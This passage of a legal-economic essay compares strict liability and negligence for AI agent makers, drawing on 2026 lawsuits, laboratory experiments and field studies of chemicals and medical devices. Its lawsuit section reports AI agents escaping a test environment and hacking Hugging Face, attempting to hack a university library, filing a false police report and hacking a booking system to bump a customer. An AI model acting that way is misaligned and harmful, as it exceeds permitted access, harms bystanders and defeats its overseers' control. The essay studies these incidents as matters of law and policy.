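Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case is now pending before a federal appeals court, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber and other business groups want the court to throw out the verdict. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked for the same in a brief filed on July 9, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court doesn't throw out the verdict, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times compensation, which would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million.

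It is unclear how much the verdict damaged Tesla's reputation for safety. It came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had greatly improved its technology by then. Jacob and Shapira explain that customers react to past conduct mainly when they expect it to recur. An agent maker might replace its model many times in six years, so buyers would soon stop caring about evidence of a particular fault, though evidence that managers ignore warnings would stay relevant for longer.

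Jacob and Shapira use an earlier Tesla crash, in 2016, to illustrate how an inquiry into fault can inform buyers. Tesla's shares fell 3 percent on the day the news broke. Seven months later, the federal road safety regulator found no defect in the collision-avoidance system and attributed the crash to the driver. Press coverage then became much more favourable. But a regulator can investigate fault whichever liability rule applies, so the example is a stronger argument for investigations than for negligence liability. Jacob and Shapira reply that regulators lack the resources to investigate every accident.

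### The first lawsuits over agents

On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI platform. The nonprofit accuses OpenAI of knowingly entering another company's computers without permission, which is a crime in California. It also relies on a state law that prevents a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

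This case will not test either liability rule directly, because the nonprofit was not the victim and wants an order to prevent a repeat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The nonprofit's main factual allegation, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, is that OpenAI knew that hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. Discovery would therefore probably focus on alerts and internal warnings. The court could decide the case without asking whether more research would have predicted the breakout.

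In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI did not discover the Hugging Face breach until days afterwards. If that is true, a court could recognise the monitoring failure without needing a technical standard for how attentive monitoring should be. The groups also cite news reports of other incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Journalists had therefore exposed these incidents before any discovery in the case.

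More evidence may follow, since more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that if courts regard AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to apply strict liability to its makers under current law. Victims would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and would need discovery to do it.

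Minor accidents are unlikely to lead to discovery. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. An incident like this could reveal a dangerous tendency, but few people would pay for a lawsuit over a lost place in a class.

### Why haste is easier to show than inadequate research

The most striking allegations in these cases concern events, such as a launch moved to an earlier date, an overruled employee or a warning that nobody acted on. Jurors can understand these events, which have dates and witnesses, without knowing how to test a model. None of the cases has yet set a standard for how much research is enough. Even if the Raine family proved that OpenAI had cut months of evaluation to a week, a jury would still have to estimate what testers would have found in the missing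 months.

The allegation is also powerful because OpenAI had supposedly planned a longer evaluation. If a company had planned only one week from the start, plaintiffs could not accuse it of cutting its testing short. Similarly, plaintiffs can accuse a company of overruling its safety staff only if it employs people who object. Exposure in court may therefore lead companies to keep their promises about testing, but it may also lead them to promise less and discourage written objections.

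Expert witnesses could supply part of the missing standard. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) suggests judging AI developers by professional custom, as courts judge doctors. Experts would then have to testify about what developers ordinarily do, which could expose a company that tested less than its peers, but not one that matched its peers when all of them tested too little. Choi also says that courts would not expect a reasonable developer to use cutting-edge research not yet established in practice.

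A few contested cases can show that some internal decisions come to light, but not how often discovery exposes shallow testing, which is the probability that determined whether the database agent's maker tested. Lawyers tend to choose cases with severe harm and striking facts, and many other claims settle or never reach a court. The cases also cannot show that companies test more because they fear exposure, since nobody has observed the same companies under a different liability rule.

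## Laboratory experiments comparing the two rules

In laboratory experiments, economists pay participants to act as companies and let accidents happen at random. They can put similar participants under different liability rules and record every precaution, including those a real court would never see. An ideal experiment would test the model's prediction that strict liability gives companies a financial incentive to take hidden precautions and negligence does not.

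### Accidents with a single injurer

The first experiment of this kind was *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990). Over 35 rounds, players chose how much to spend on care from a wide range of levels. An accident cost the player money but harmed nobody else. In theory, both rules should have produced the same care if the negligence standard was set at the efficient level. Players under negligence consistently met the standard when it was at that level or not far above it. Players under strict liability were erratic, spending too much on care in the early rounds and too little in the last ones.

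Negligence probably did better because injurers can learn from the standard how much care to take, whereas under strict liability they have to work it out. Negligence doesn't have this advantage for hidden precautions, because courts set no standard for them.

In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013) added a real victim. They recruited 192 undergraduates at the University of Jena in Germany, 180 of whom qualified for the main experiment by adding up numbers. An injurer began with 40 units of laboratory money, worth about 6.70 euros. Each of five rounds carried a 5 percent chance of an accident that wiped out another participant's 30 or 50 units. The injurer could pay 1 unit to lower that chance to 1 percent. Everyone played the five rounds twice, deciding as an injurer each time, and learned only afterwards whether they had been the injurer or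 the victim.

Angelova and colleagues describe the precaution as something the authorities cannot observe. But their negligence rule worked as if a court had observed it perfectly, because an injurer who had paid for the precaution in the round of the accident owed nothing. An injurer who had not paid owed the victim's loss, up to whatever the injurer had left.

| Rule | Predicted rate of taking the precaution | Actual rate | Players who almost never took it | Players who almost always took it |
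|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 66% | 8% | 37% |
| Negligence | 100% | 70% | 10% | 43% |

The gap between strict liability and negligence is small enough to be due to chance. The incentives were also tiny. When the victim had 30 units, a player under strict liability could pay 1 unit to save 1.2 units in expected damages, a net gain of about 3 euro cents. Under negligence the gain was about 8 cents. It is unsurprising that many players ignored such small incentives.

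The more useful comparison for hidden precautions is between strict liability and no liability. Players who face no liability can stand in for agent makers that already meet the court's standard for visible care under negligence, because neither has a legal reason to take a hidden precaution. The players without liability took the precaution 50 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for those under strict liability. The difference is in the predicted direction but far smaller than the model implies.

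The gap was 21 percentage points when the injurer could afford to compensate the victim fully, but only 11 points, and statistically weak, when the injurer could not. The stand-in is also imperfect, because these players had not first complied with a legal standard. A company that has complied might feel it has done enough, or might be in the habit of taking care.

### Auditing experiments

Investors can hardly tell how thoroughly an auditor has checked a company's accounts on their behalf, so an auditor's effort resembles an AI agent maker's testing more closely than most precautions do. In *The Methodology of Laboratory Markets and Its Implications for Agency Research* (DeJong, Forsythe and Uecker, 1985), business students at the University of Iowa bought and sold services in eight sessions of seven people. The quality of the services was the same under negligence and strict liability,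 as the theory predicted.

In *Negligence versus Strict Liability Regimes in Auditing*, Dopuch and King (1990; published 1992) compared the two rules in a laboratory market for audits. Their study and several successors kept the cost of an auditor's effort fixed and varied the expected cost of litigation. According to *Uncertain Litigation Cost and Seller Behavior* (Zhang, Church and Ackert, 1998), these experiments showed that the legal system can have important effects on economic efficiency.

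Zhang and colleagues did the reverse, varying the cost of effort under a court that made mistakes. Their 72 business and economics students played in groups of six for 30 rounds and earned about $18 on average. They competed to investigate projects for a buyer played by a computer. Half the projects were bad and would lose the buyer $10. Students mistook a bad project for a good one 60 percent of the time after low effort and 40 percent of the time after high effort. When the buyer lost money, the simulated court held the student liable in 90 percent of cases after low effort and 40 percent after high effort.

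Such a court resembles one that applies a vague standard, since effort improves the auditor's chances of avoiding liability but doesn't guarantee it. The experiment had no strict liability group. Only the first row of the table describes the court in the experiment, and the other rows are calculations, from the same payoffs, of what other courts would have rewarded. The table uses the version in which the loser pays all legal costs.

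| Court | Expected damages with low effort | Expected damages with high effort | Saving from high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees effort imperfectly (90% or 40% liable) | $2.70 | $0.80 | $1.90 |
| Requires high effort and sees it perfectly | $3.00 | $0 | $3.00 |
| Applies strict liability | $3.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Cannot see effort and finds 40% liable regardless | $1.20 | $0.80 | $0.40 |
| Cannot see effort and never finds liability | $0 | $0 | $0 |

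High effort by the auditor prevents $1 of expected loss to the buyer, and under strict liability it lowers the auditor's expected liability by the same $1. It lowers expected liability by $3 under the clear negligence standard and by almost $2 under the vague one, because effort also helps the auditor in court. If the court learns nothing about effort, the reduction in liability is smaller than the social value of the effort, as the model predicts for hidden precautions.

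The students followed these incentives only loosely. High effort cost an extra $1, $2 or $3, depending on the session. At $1, it was clearly the cheaper choice, but they chose it slightly less than half the time. They chose it about as often at $2, when it no longer saved them money, and less than 10 percent of the time at $3. In a second version, in which each side paid its own legal costs, they chose high effort slightly more than half the time at $1 and slightly less than a third of the time at $2 and $3.

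Zhang and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the difficulty of estimating litigation costs. Settlement offers support this explanation, since only 26 percent matched the theory when each side paid its own costs, and 37 percent when the loser paid. But the students did not have to cover their losses, which may have made them less careful. The experiment also had no strict liability group, so it cannot show whether the students would have calculated better with no uncertainty about the court.

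Strict liability does not seem to prevent poor calculation. In *An Experimental Investigation of Auditors' Liability* (King and Schwartz, 2000), participants played under strict liability or negligence, each with two ways of measuring damages. Their choices mostly moved in the predicted direction but differed from the predicted amounts. Auditors forecast investors' behaviour most accurately under strict liability with damages based on what investors had actually spent, but they were also least likely under that rule to choose the most profitable response to their own forecast.

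Players may also react too strongly to recent events. In *Legal Penalties and Audit Quality* (King and Schwartz, 1999), a penalty sometimes raised an auditor's effort and sometimes lowered it. The largest changes came soon after the penalty, although a player who already expected occasional penalties had no reason to change anything. If companies behave the same way, a single large judgment could raise or lower an agent maker's testing budget without bringing it closer to the right level.

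Yu (2006), in *Credibility of Financial Reporting and Auditor Independence Under Alternative Legal Systems*, designed a closer comparison of strict liability with negligence, in which the court makes errors. After an honest audit failure, the negligence court would hold the auditor liable 30 percent of the time if effort had been high and 70 percent if it had been low. Yu reports only that preliminary results generally supported the model. Effort is still partly visible in this design because the court's decisions depend on it.

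### How mock jurors set the standard

Participants in these experiments knew the odds of liability in advance, but real juries decide after the harm. Accounting researchers have studied how mock jurors judge auditors. *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations* (Kadous, 2000) found that the consequences of a failed audit can change the standard of care that jurors apply. *Malleable Standards of Care Required by Jurors When Assessing Auditor Negligence* (Maksymov and Nelson, 2017) reports four further experiments on how that standard relates to audit quality and the verdict.

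If jurors demand more care when the consequences are worse, careful companies will lose lawsuits more often after the most harmful accidents. Negligence would then work more like strict liability for those accidents and reward hidden precautions more. But Calfee and Craswell's analysis suggests that companies might also add visible precautions to impress a jury.

*The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision* presents experimental evidence that jurors are less inclined to find an auditor negligent when the accounts conform to a precise rule than when they conform to a vaguer one. A precise rule on confirmation steps could therefore give an agent maker more protection in court but less reason to test deeply.

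### Motives that the model leaves out

In the Jena experiment, players without liability chose to take care half the time, although care brought them no financial benefit. *Unpacking Negligence Liability* distinguishes four reasons people take care under negligence law: reluctance to harm a bystander, respect for a norm, fear of blame and the damages. The economic model includes only the damages.

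These other motives can affect even precautions that nobody else can observe. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) reports an experiment with 308 participants in Bonn, half of them potential injurers with 750 points each. An injurer could spend up to 240 points to lower the chance of an accident from 100 percent to as little as 20 percent, and the victim never learned how much the injurer had spent. The victim lost 300 points if an accident happened. Depending on the group, the injurer then paid nothing, paid the victim 270 points, or paid a 270-point fine that went to charity.

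A player who cared only about money would have spent 45 points on care whether the payment was damages or a fine. But players spent about 25 percent more on average under damages than under fines. Both groups spent more than the group that owed nothing. Strict liability may therefore encourage hidden care partly because people want to avoid harming someone they would have to compensate. The experiment had no negligence group, so it cannot show whether negligence has a similar effect.

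Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet compared the two rules in *Laws and Norms*. Participants chose between actions that benefited themselves but could impose losses on strangers. In some groups, enforcement was too weak for the expected damages to deter anyone. Liability still made participants give more weight to other people's losses, and the effect appeared stronger under strict liability. If this applied to companies, strict liability would encourage hidden precautions even when victims recovered too little to make those precautions profitable. But the experiment's negligence rule required damages only when an action did more harm than good, and real courts often cannot tell whether it did.

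In the second set of rounds in the Jena experiment, however, players without liability took the precaution more often when the victim stood to lose more, while players under either liability rule did not. Angelova and colleagues suggest that liability may crowd out concern about the size of the harm. This is weak evidence, since the difference appeared in only one of the two sets of rounds.

### What a direct test would need

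None of these experiments isolates the prediction about hidden care. Isolating it would require giving each player two precautions and letting the court see only one. *Efficiency of sharing liability rules* (Garcia, Jacob and Lambert, 2020) modelled safety investment that the regulator could not observe, but it compared two ways of dividing liability between firms.

A simple version of the experiment could adapt the Jena payoffs. Suppose there is a 9 percent chance of an accident that destroys the victim's 30 units, and each precaution costs 1 unit and lowers that chance by 4 percentage points. Under strict liability, each precaution reduces the damages a player can expect to pay by 1.2 units, so the player should buy both. Under negligence, a player who has bought the visible precaution owes nothing, so buying the hidden one saves nothing. Researchers could then test whether players under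 negligence skip the hidden precaution, and whether more of them do so than players who face no liability. The payoffs would need to be scaled up from Jena's so that a mistake costs more than a few cents.

Even a direct test would not settle how companies behave. The Jena students earned an average of 8.65 euros for an hour's work. They knew the exact probability of an accident and had an on-screen calculator to work out the risk over several rounds. No agent maker knows how much another month of testing would lower its risk. Makers may also wait far longer for feedback. A maker with a 6 percent annual chance of a major accident would have one about every 17 years on average, and by then the managers who chose the testing budget may have left.

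Companies can employ analysts and lawyers, so they may make fewer arithmetic mistakes than students. They may also be less able to act on conscience if competitors can undercut them by spending less on safety. In the Jena experiment, players who rated themselves as more selfish took the precaution less often when there was no liability, but selfishness made no clear difference under either liability rule. The students rated themselves after playing, so some may have based their ratings on how they had just played. But if companies resemble the more selfish players, strict liability could increase their hidden precautions by more than the average difference of 16 percentage points found among students.

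## Field studies from other industries

Companies have far more at stake than students in a laboratory, and economists have studied how some companies responded when their liability changed. These field studies measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: fewer accidents, more research, and more safety research. An agent maker could reduce accidents by refusing to sell to firms that hold medical appointments, without doing any research. It could do more research and cause more accidents, if the research led to new kinds of agent. It could also do more safety research by running tests that its agent was sure to pass, which would not prevent any harm.

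### Chemical spills under the two rules

The closest comparison of strict liability with negligence concerns pollution. Federal law makes polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the most contaminated sites in the United States, and most states have their own laws for other sites. Under these state laws, 27 states imposed strict liability in 1987 and 40 did by 1995, while the others relied on negligence. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, used these differences to compare the two rules. They had no data on what companies spent on care, so they counted the people injured in chemical spills at plants each year from 1987 to 1995, in all 50 states and the District of Columbia.

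Their answer depended on the method.

| Method | Injuries under strict liability, compared with negligence | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Compare states, adjusting for industry and population | More than twice as many | States with dangerous plants may choose strict liability |
| Also adjust for each state's fixed characteristics | About 40% more | States may switch because their spills are getting worse |
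| Also model why states adopt strict liability | About half as many | The factors that predict adoption may affect injuries in other ways |

Alberini and Austin found that states with many spills and injuries in one year were more likely to have strict liability in the next. The law may therefore have been a response to the spills, even though the first two results seem to show that it makes plants more dangerous. Their third method estimates how likely each state was to have strict liability, given its past spills, industries, education and politics, and uses that probability in place of the actual law.

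This correction has weaknesses. For example, states where fewer adults had finished high school were less likely to adopt strict liability. If those states also had more injuries for some other reason, such as poorer training, strict liability would look more protective than it was. Alberini and Austin also used a simpler kind of margin of error because they could not compute the kind their method calls for. As a check, they looked only at strict liability states and found that injuries fell by about 10 percent for every five years the rule had been in place. That calculation did not adjust for national trends, so a general improvement in plant safety could explain the decline.

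The laws also made polluters pay mainly for cleanup. Where they required compensation for victims, it usually covered only things like replacement drinking water or temporary housing. The injuries in the study therefore indicate how serious the spills were, but these laws did not make polluters pay for most of them.

In the published version, Alberini and Austin (2002) again concluded that strict liability reduced both the frequency and the severity of releases. This is moderate evidence for the first of the three outcomes, fewer accidents, but it doesn't show which precautions the companies took. They might have installed better valves, which any inspector could see, or taken precautions that are hard to observe, such as supervising night shifts more closely.

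### Risky work at small plants

The effect also differed between large and small plants. In strict liability states, a 1 percent increase in the number of manufacturing plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with 1.24 percent more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no clear difference. In negligence states, a 1 percent increase in the number of larger plants was associated with 1.73 percent more injuries. Alberini and Austin suspect that strict liability led large companies to pass dangerous work to small ones, which lose little if they cannot pay damages.

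They give an example that predates these laws. In 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two of its former employees. Emissions from the plant occasionally stopped nearby traffic. The federal environmental agency later fined Life Sciences Products $3.8 million, but the company was by then worth $32 and never paid.

The evidence that this was common is indirect. Alberini and Austin had no data on assets, so they used the number of employees at each plant instead, but a small plant can belong to a rich company. In the 2002 version, they report that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown under strict liability. Existing small firms may instead have specialised in riskier processes.

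An AI model developer could similarly leave the most dangerous uses to small companies that build agents on its model. Holding only those companies strictly liable would then do little to encourage hidden precautions.

### Research spending and medical patents

Two large studies found that liability tends to be associated with more innovation. Critics of product liability often say instead that it discourages innovation. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, for instance, argues that product liability often blocks new products that would reduce accidents.

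Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers in the mid-1980s, using the cost of liability insurance as a measure of each company's exposure. Liability costs at the average level raised research spending relative to company size by 15 percent, but very high costs reduced it. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which fits the growing number of lawsuits over defective designs at the time.

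Viscusi and Moore compared different companies rather than following the same ones through a change in the law. This is the main threat to their result, because companies with novel and complicated products may pay higher premiums and also do more research, without either causing the other. Their result also concerns the amount of research, some of which may have had nothing to do with safety.

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) studies the caps that many American states have placed on what patients can recover for pain and suffering. In patent data from 1985 to 2005, the caps were associated with about 14 percent fewer medical instrument patents, whereas they should have led to more new devices if liability discouraged innovation. The fall was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and negligible in dentistry and optics.

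States choose when to introduce damages caps, so the states that introduced them may have differed from the others in other ways. Galasso and Luo found no similar fall in patents for non-medical measuring instruments, so a general decline in patenting in those states is an unlikely explanation. Most of the effect came from inventors in states that had introduced caps, many of them practising doctors.

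The proposed explanation is that doctors buy some devices to protect themselves from lawsuits, so demand for those devices falls when lawsuits cost less. Malpractice law is a form of negligence, and doctors can easily prove to a court that they used a safer device. The study is therefore good evidence that negligence can encourage research into *verifiable* precautions, but it gives no reason to expect the same for precautions that would not help a doctor in court.

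### Liability for suppliers

Liability can also stop innovation when it falls on a company with little to gain from the product. In 1990, Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits. In a January 1993 letter, which Galasso and Luo reprint, DuPont told customers it was changing its policy because of the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers.

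*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. Polymer patents did not fall, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of the polymer market.

Galasso and Luo compared American implant companies with foreign ones to test whether patenting had fallen because patients lost confidence in implants, rather than because materials were scarce. The foreign companies sold into the same market but had better access to foreign polymers. The American companies' patents fell relative to those of the foreign companies. In 1998, Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making implants, and implant patents began to recover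 four to five years later.

Galasso and Luo expect this could happen again in AI and robotics, where small start-ups may depend on large suppliers. If courts made a model developer pay for the accidents of every database agent built on its model, this concentrated liability would give the developer a reason to do research that protects them all, as in the example of the four competing companies. But if database agents brought in little of its revenue, the developer might find it cheaper to ban that use. There would then be fewer accidents and less research, and the software firms would lose a useful product.

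### Device makers in court

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020 and looked separately at new products, patents and safety. While a company was defending a large group of lawsuits over one type of device, its chance of submitting a new device of that type for approval in a given year fell by about 40 percent. The chance fell about half as much for rivals selling the same type. Introductions of new devices recovered by around the second year after the suits ended.

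The companies did not patent less during the lawsuits, and they filed more patents that mentioned safety or failures. That increase ended when the lawsuits did. Unlike most of the evidence so far, this finding concerns research aimed at safety. But Galasso and Luo identified that research from words in patent titles and abstracts, and patents are public. Their method would miss unpatented safety work, and a company might have done a great deal of it before or after the suits.

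Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits also appeared safer, because deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported. Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so they could not calculate the risk per patient. Doctors may also have stopped using the types of device involved in the lawsuits on their sickest patients.

Companies may postpone new products because plaintiffs can present a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. This would give an agent maker a reason to delay retraining an agent after an accident, besides the reasons already described for not looking for the fault.

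Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some manufacturers report problems in a summary format that it did not publish, and the unpublished database grew to 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but additional unpublished reports had no effect. They used this contrast, and a 2008 Supreme Court decision that protected some devices from lawsuits, to check that the lawsuits themselves were slowing new products. The finding also suggests that a company has little to fear from accidents that stay out of public view, whichever liability rule applies.

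### Vaccines and deregulated devices

Other evidence comes from policies that reduced liability or regulation. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studied three American policies that increased the use of existing vaccines, comparing the diseases they affected with other diseases. Clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases rose 2.5-fold. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, the policies were a recommendation to vaccinate infants against hepatitis B, Medicare coverage of flu vaccines, and a 1986 compensation fund that protected makers of childhood vaccines from lawsuits.

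Of the policies, only the fund changed liability, so the 2.5-fold increase does not measure the effect of liability. An earlier version of the study, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, reports that the response appeared only in clinical trials, the last stage of development. Finkelstein detected no increase in earlier research or in patents. The policies seem to have brought existing ideas to market sooner without encouraging a search for new ones. Because the study compares so few diseases, other influences on research into those diseases could also have affected the results.

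*The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* argues that when the FDA's requirements already bind the makers of medical products, liability may raise prices without making the products safer. This is plausible if the requirements cover every precaution that matters, but much less so if safety also depends on work the regulator cannot check.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studies medical devices that the FDA moved into a lower risk class with lighter rules. In one draft, Rogers finds that serious injuries and deaths from defects did not rise significantly after the change, and that problems became less frequent for some types of device. Rogers suggests that manufacturers may have paid more attention to safety because their risk of being sued had increased. If so, liability encouraged precautions that the regulator no longer required. But the quality of new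 patents also rose after the change, so better technology could explain the improvement just as well.

### What accident rates could reveal

None of these studies measured a hidden precaution, because precautions that leave no evidence for a court usually leave none for an economist either. However, an economist can compare accident rates across hundreds of companies, while a court has to decide whether one company was careful.

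If researchers knew which visible precautions each agent maker took and how much customers used its agents, they could compare makers that had the same visible precautions but faced different liability rules. In the running example, a maker with a confirmation step has a 6 percent annual risk of a major accident without deep testing and a 2 percent risk with it. If such makers had major accidents in 6 percent of years under negligence and 3.6 percent under strict liability, the researchers could infer, without observing any tests, that none tested deeply under negligence and about 60 percent did under strict liability.

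They would need a lot of data, however. With 500 years of operation under each rule (for example, 50 makers for ten years), these rates would produce 30 accidents under one rule and 18 under the other. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time even if the rules made no difference.

The gap could also have other causes:

- Researchers may have missed some visible precautions, and the effect of these would look like hidden care.
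- Makers with few assets may drop the confirmation step under strict liability. Those that keep it would then be richer on average, and might test more under any rule.
- Customers and clinics may make more backups under negligence because they expect to bear the loss. This would make hidden care by makers under strict liability look smaller than it was.
- A maker that pays for every accident has more reason to keep accidents quiet.

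Researchers could rule out some of these explanations by looking at the type of accident. A confirmation step prevents sudden deletions but doesn't stop an agent from slowly corrupting records during ordinary updates. If strict liability also reduced slow corruption, differences in the quality of confirmation steps could not explain that reduction.

### How AI agents differ

Several features of the agent market would make such a study harder than Alberini and Austin's. They also make it risky to apply results from chemicals or medical devices directly to agents.

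- Agents change quickly, while the device lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Accidents could fall after a change in the law simply because the new models were better.
- There are few independent companies. Because most agents rely on one of three model families, a fault in one model could cause accidents at many companies at once. Galasso and Luo's 45 companies sold more than 2,000 types of device, which allowed many more comparisons.
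- Makers release the same agent in many countries. A chemical plant is in one state, but an agent maker will probably choose one level of testing for all its customers. If strict liability covered only 20 percent of the harm, and careful makers paid nothing for the rest, deep testing would save the maker $0.8 million and cost $2 million. It would not test, though it would have done so if strict liability had applied everywhere. If it did test, customers under negligence would benefit equally, and a comparison between places would again show no difference.
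- There is little claims history. Galasso and Luo could draw on more than 215,000 lawsuits, and Viscusi and Moore on premiums from an established insurance market. An insurer of agent makers has few past claims from which to tell a careful maker from a careless one.

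## Industry custom and the safety work AI companies do beyond it

An insurer with few past claims to study, or a court with no agreed measure of good testing, will probably compare an agent maker with its competitors. Under negligence, that comparison can decide the case. The comparison matters most for alignment work that no competitor does, because a maker that skips this work still matches its competitors.

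### The tugs without radios

In March 1928, the tug *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio broadcasts had warned of the weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one tug line supplied its crews with radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand, who later wrote the decision behind the Hand formula, still held the tugs' owner liable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt "new and available devices", and that courts ultimately decide what precautions are required.

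Custom still carries great weight. Departing from it is strong evidence of negligence, and a company that followed it can cite that in its defence. In medical malpractice, which is Choi's model for AI developers, following custom has traditionally been a complete defence. Under strict liability, a company that followed custom pays the same damages as one that did not.

### How far beyond custom courts might look

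Weil (2025) predicts in *The case for AI liability* that courts will ask only whether an AI company used well-established alignment techniques and safety practices, because courts usually examine carelessness narrowly. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. Similarly, he doesn't expect courts to ask whether it was reasonable to build a particular AI system when so little is known about aligning it.

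Weil's earlier essay *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a developer that does all the standard training, red teaming and evaluation before releasing a model. If a criminal then gets around the safeguards and uses the model for a huge internet scam, the developer is unlikely to be liable. Weil thinks this is probably true even if the developer's engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to work.

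Ramakrishnan expects more of negligence, since he thinks a court could find that releasing a model was itself careless. *Lance v. Wyeth*, which he cites, supports him because the Pennsylvania court was willing to ask whether a company should have sold a drug at all. *The T.J. Hooper* also shows that an entire industry can be negligent. But the drug company's liability depended on what it knew or should have known, and the tug owner could have bought a radio cheaply. Neither court expected the defendant to invent anything. Weil's prediction is therefore most convincing for alignment research that nobody has done yet, and less convincing for a published method that the whole industry ignores.

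The possibility that a court will look past custom gives a maker only a weak incentive to take precautions that its rivals don't. Suppose a monitor that no rival uses would cost the maker of the database agent $2 million a year. It would prevent $4 million of the $6 million of expected harm that remains after the confirmation step, so the Hand formula requires it. If the maker sees a 10 percent chance that a court will look past custom, and damages cover only the harm that the monitor would have prevented, it would expect to pay $400,000 a year in damages for leaving the monitor out. The maker would install the monitor only if that chance exceeded 50 percent. Under strict liability, it would install the monitor whatever its rivals did.

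### The risk of being different

Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argued in *Torts and Innovation* (2008) that reliance on custom discourages innovation. A company that uses conventional technology can cite custom in its defence, while one that uses something new must persuade a court that its choice was reasonable. In their view, the law in effect taxes innovators and subsidises companies that copy established methods.

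Suppose the customary way of training a database agent leaves $6 million of expected harm a year, and a new method that costs the same leaves $3 million. Under negligence, a maker that uses the customary method never loses in court, while one that uses the new method loses half its cases because jurors distrust it, and so expects to pay $1.5 million a year. The maker therefore keeps the customary method, although the new one would halve the harm. Under strict liability, switching would save it $3 million a year.

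This argument applies to methods that replace customary ones, but most alignment work beyond custom adds to them. A maker that runs the usual tests and then a propensity study can still show that it ran the usual tests. The main problem for such work under negligence is that the maker gets no reward for it and risks producing evidence for a plaintiff. A maker could also keep its defence by using both the old and the new training methods, but it would then pay for both.

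### When a published method becomes a duty

Once a company publishes a safety method and some rivals adopt it, a plaintiff's expert can testify that careful makers use it. Courts may then treat this once-voluntary precaution as part of the due care required of the whole industry, including the company that invented it.

Suppose the inventor of the monitor spent $5 million developing it and can run it for $1 million a year, while each rival would pay $3 million a year. If courts require the monitor and competition raises prices by the rivals' extra cost, the inventor gains about $2 million a year and recovers its investment in two and a half years. If everyone can run the monitor at the same cost, the inventor never recovers the $5 million. Under strict liability, it would save $3 million a year on its own agents even if no rival adopted the monitor.

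Publishing safety work can therefore make the negligence standard stricter over time, but only for precautions a court can recognise. Rivals that must install a monitor or repeat a published propensity study may still do it badly.

Companies can also create standards for themselves. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If OpenAI later continued a run without such documentation, a plaintiff could quote this statement against it. However, OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, which would make the quotation less damaging.

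### What was customary by 2026

The largest developers publish safety frameworks that link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

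Large developers also publish system cards, which have become more detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. Anthropic (2025) then argued in a pilot report that its models posed no significant risk of sabotage. By October 2026, the company was publishing risk reports every three to six months, as well as separate reports on how its models behaved.

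Legal requirements now overlap with some of these customs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules, and notes that some internal ones go beyond what the law requires. These frameworks focus on very large risks. OpenAI defines loss of control as an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An agent that mistakenly erases dental appointments fits this definition only loosely.

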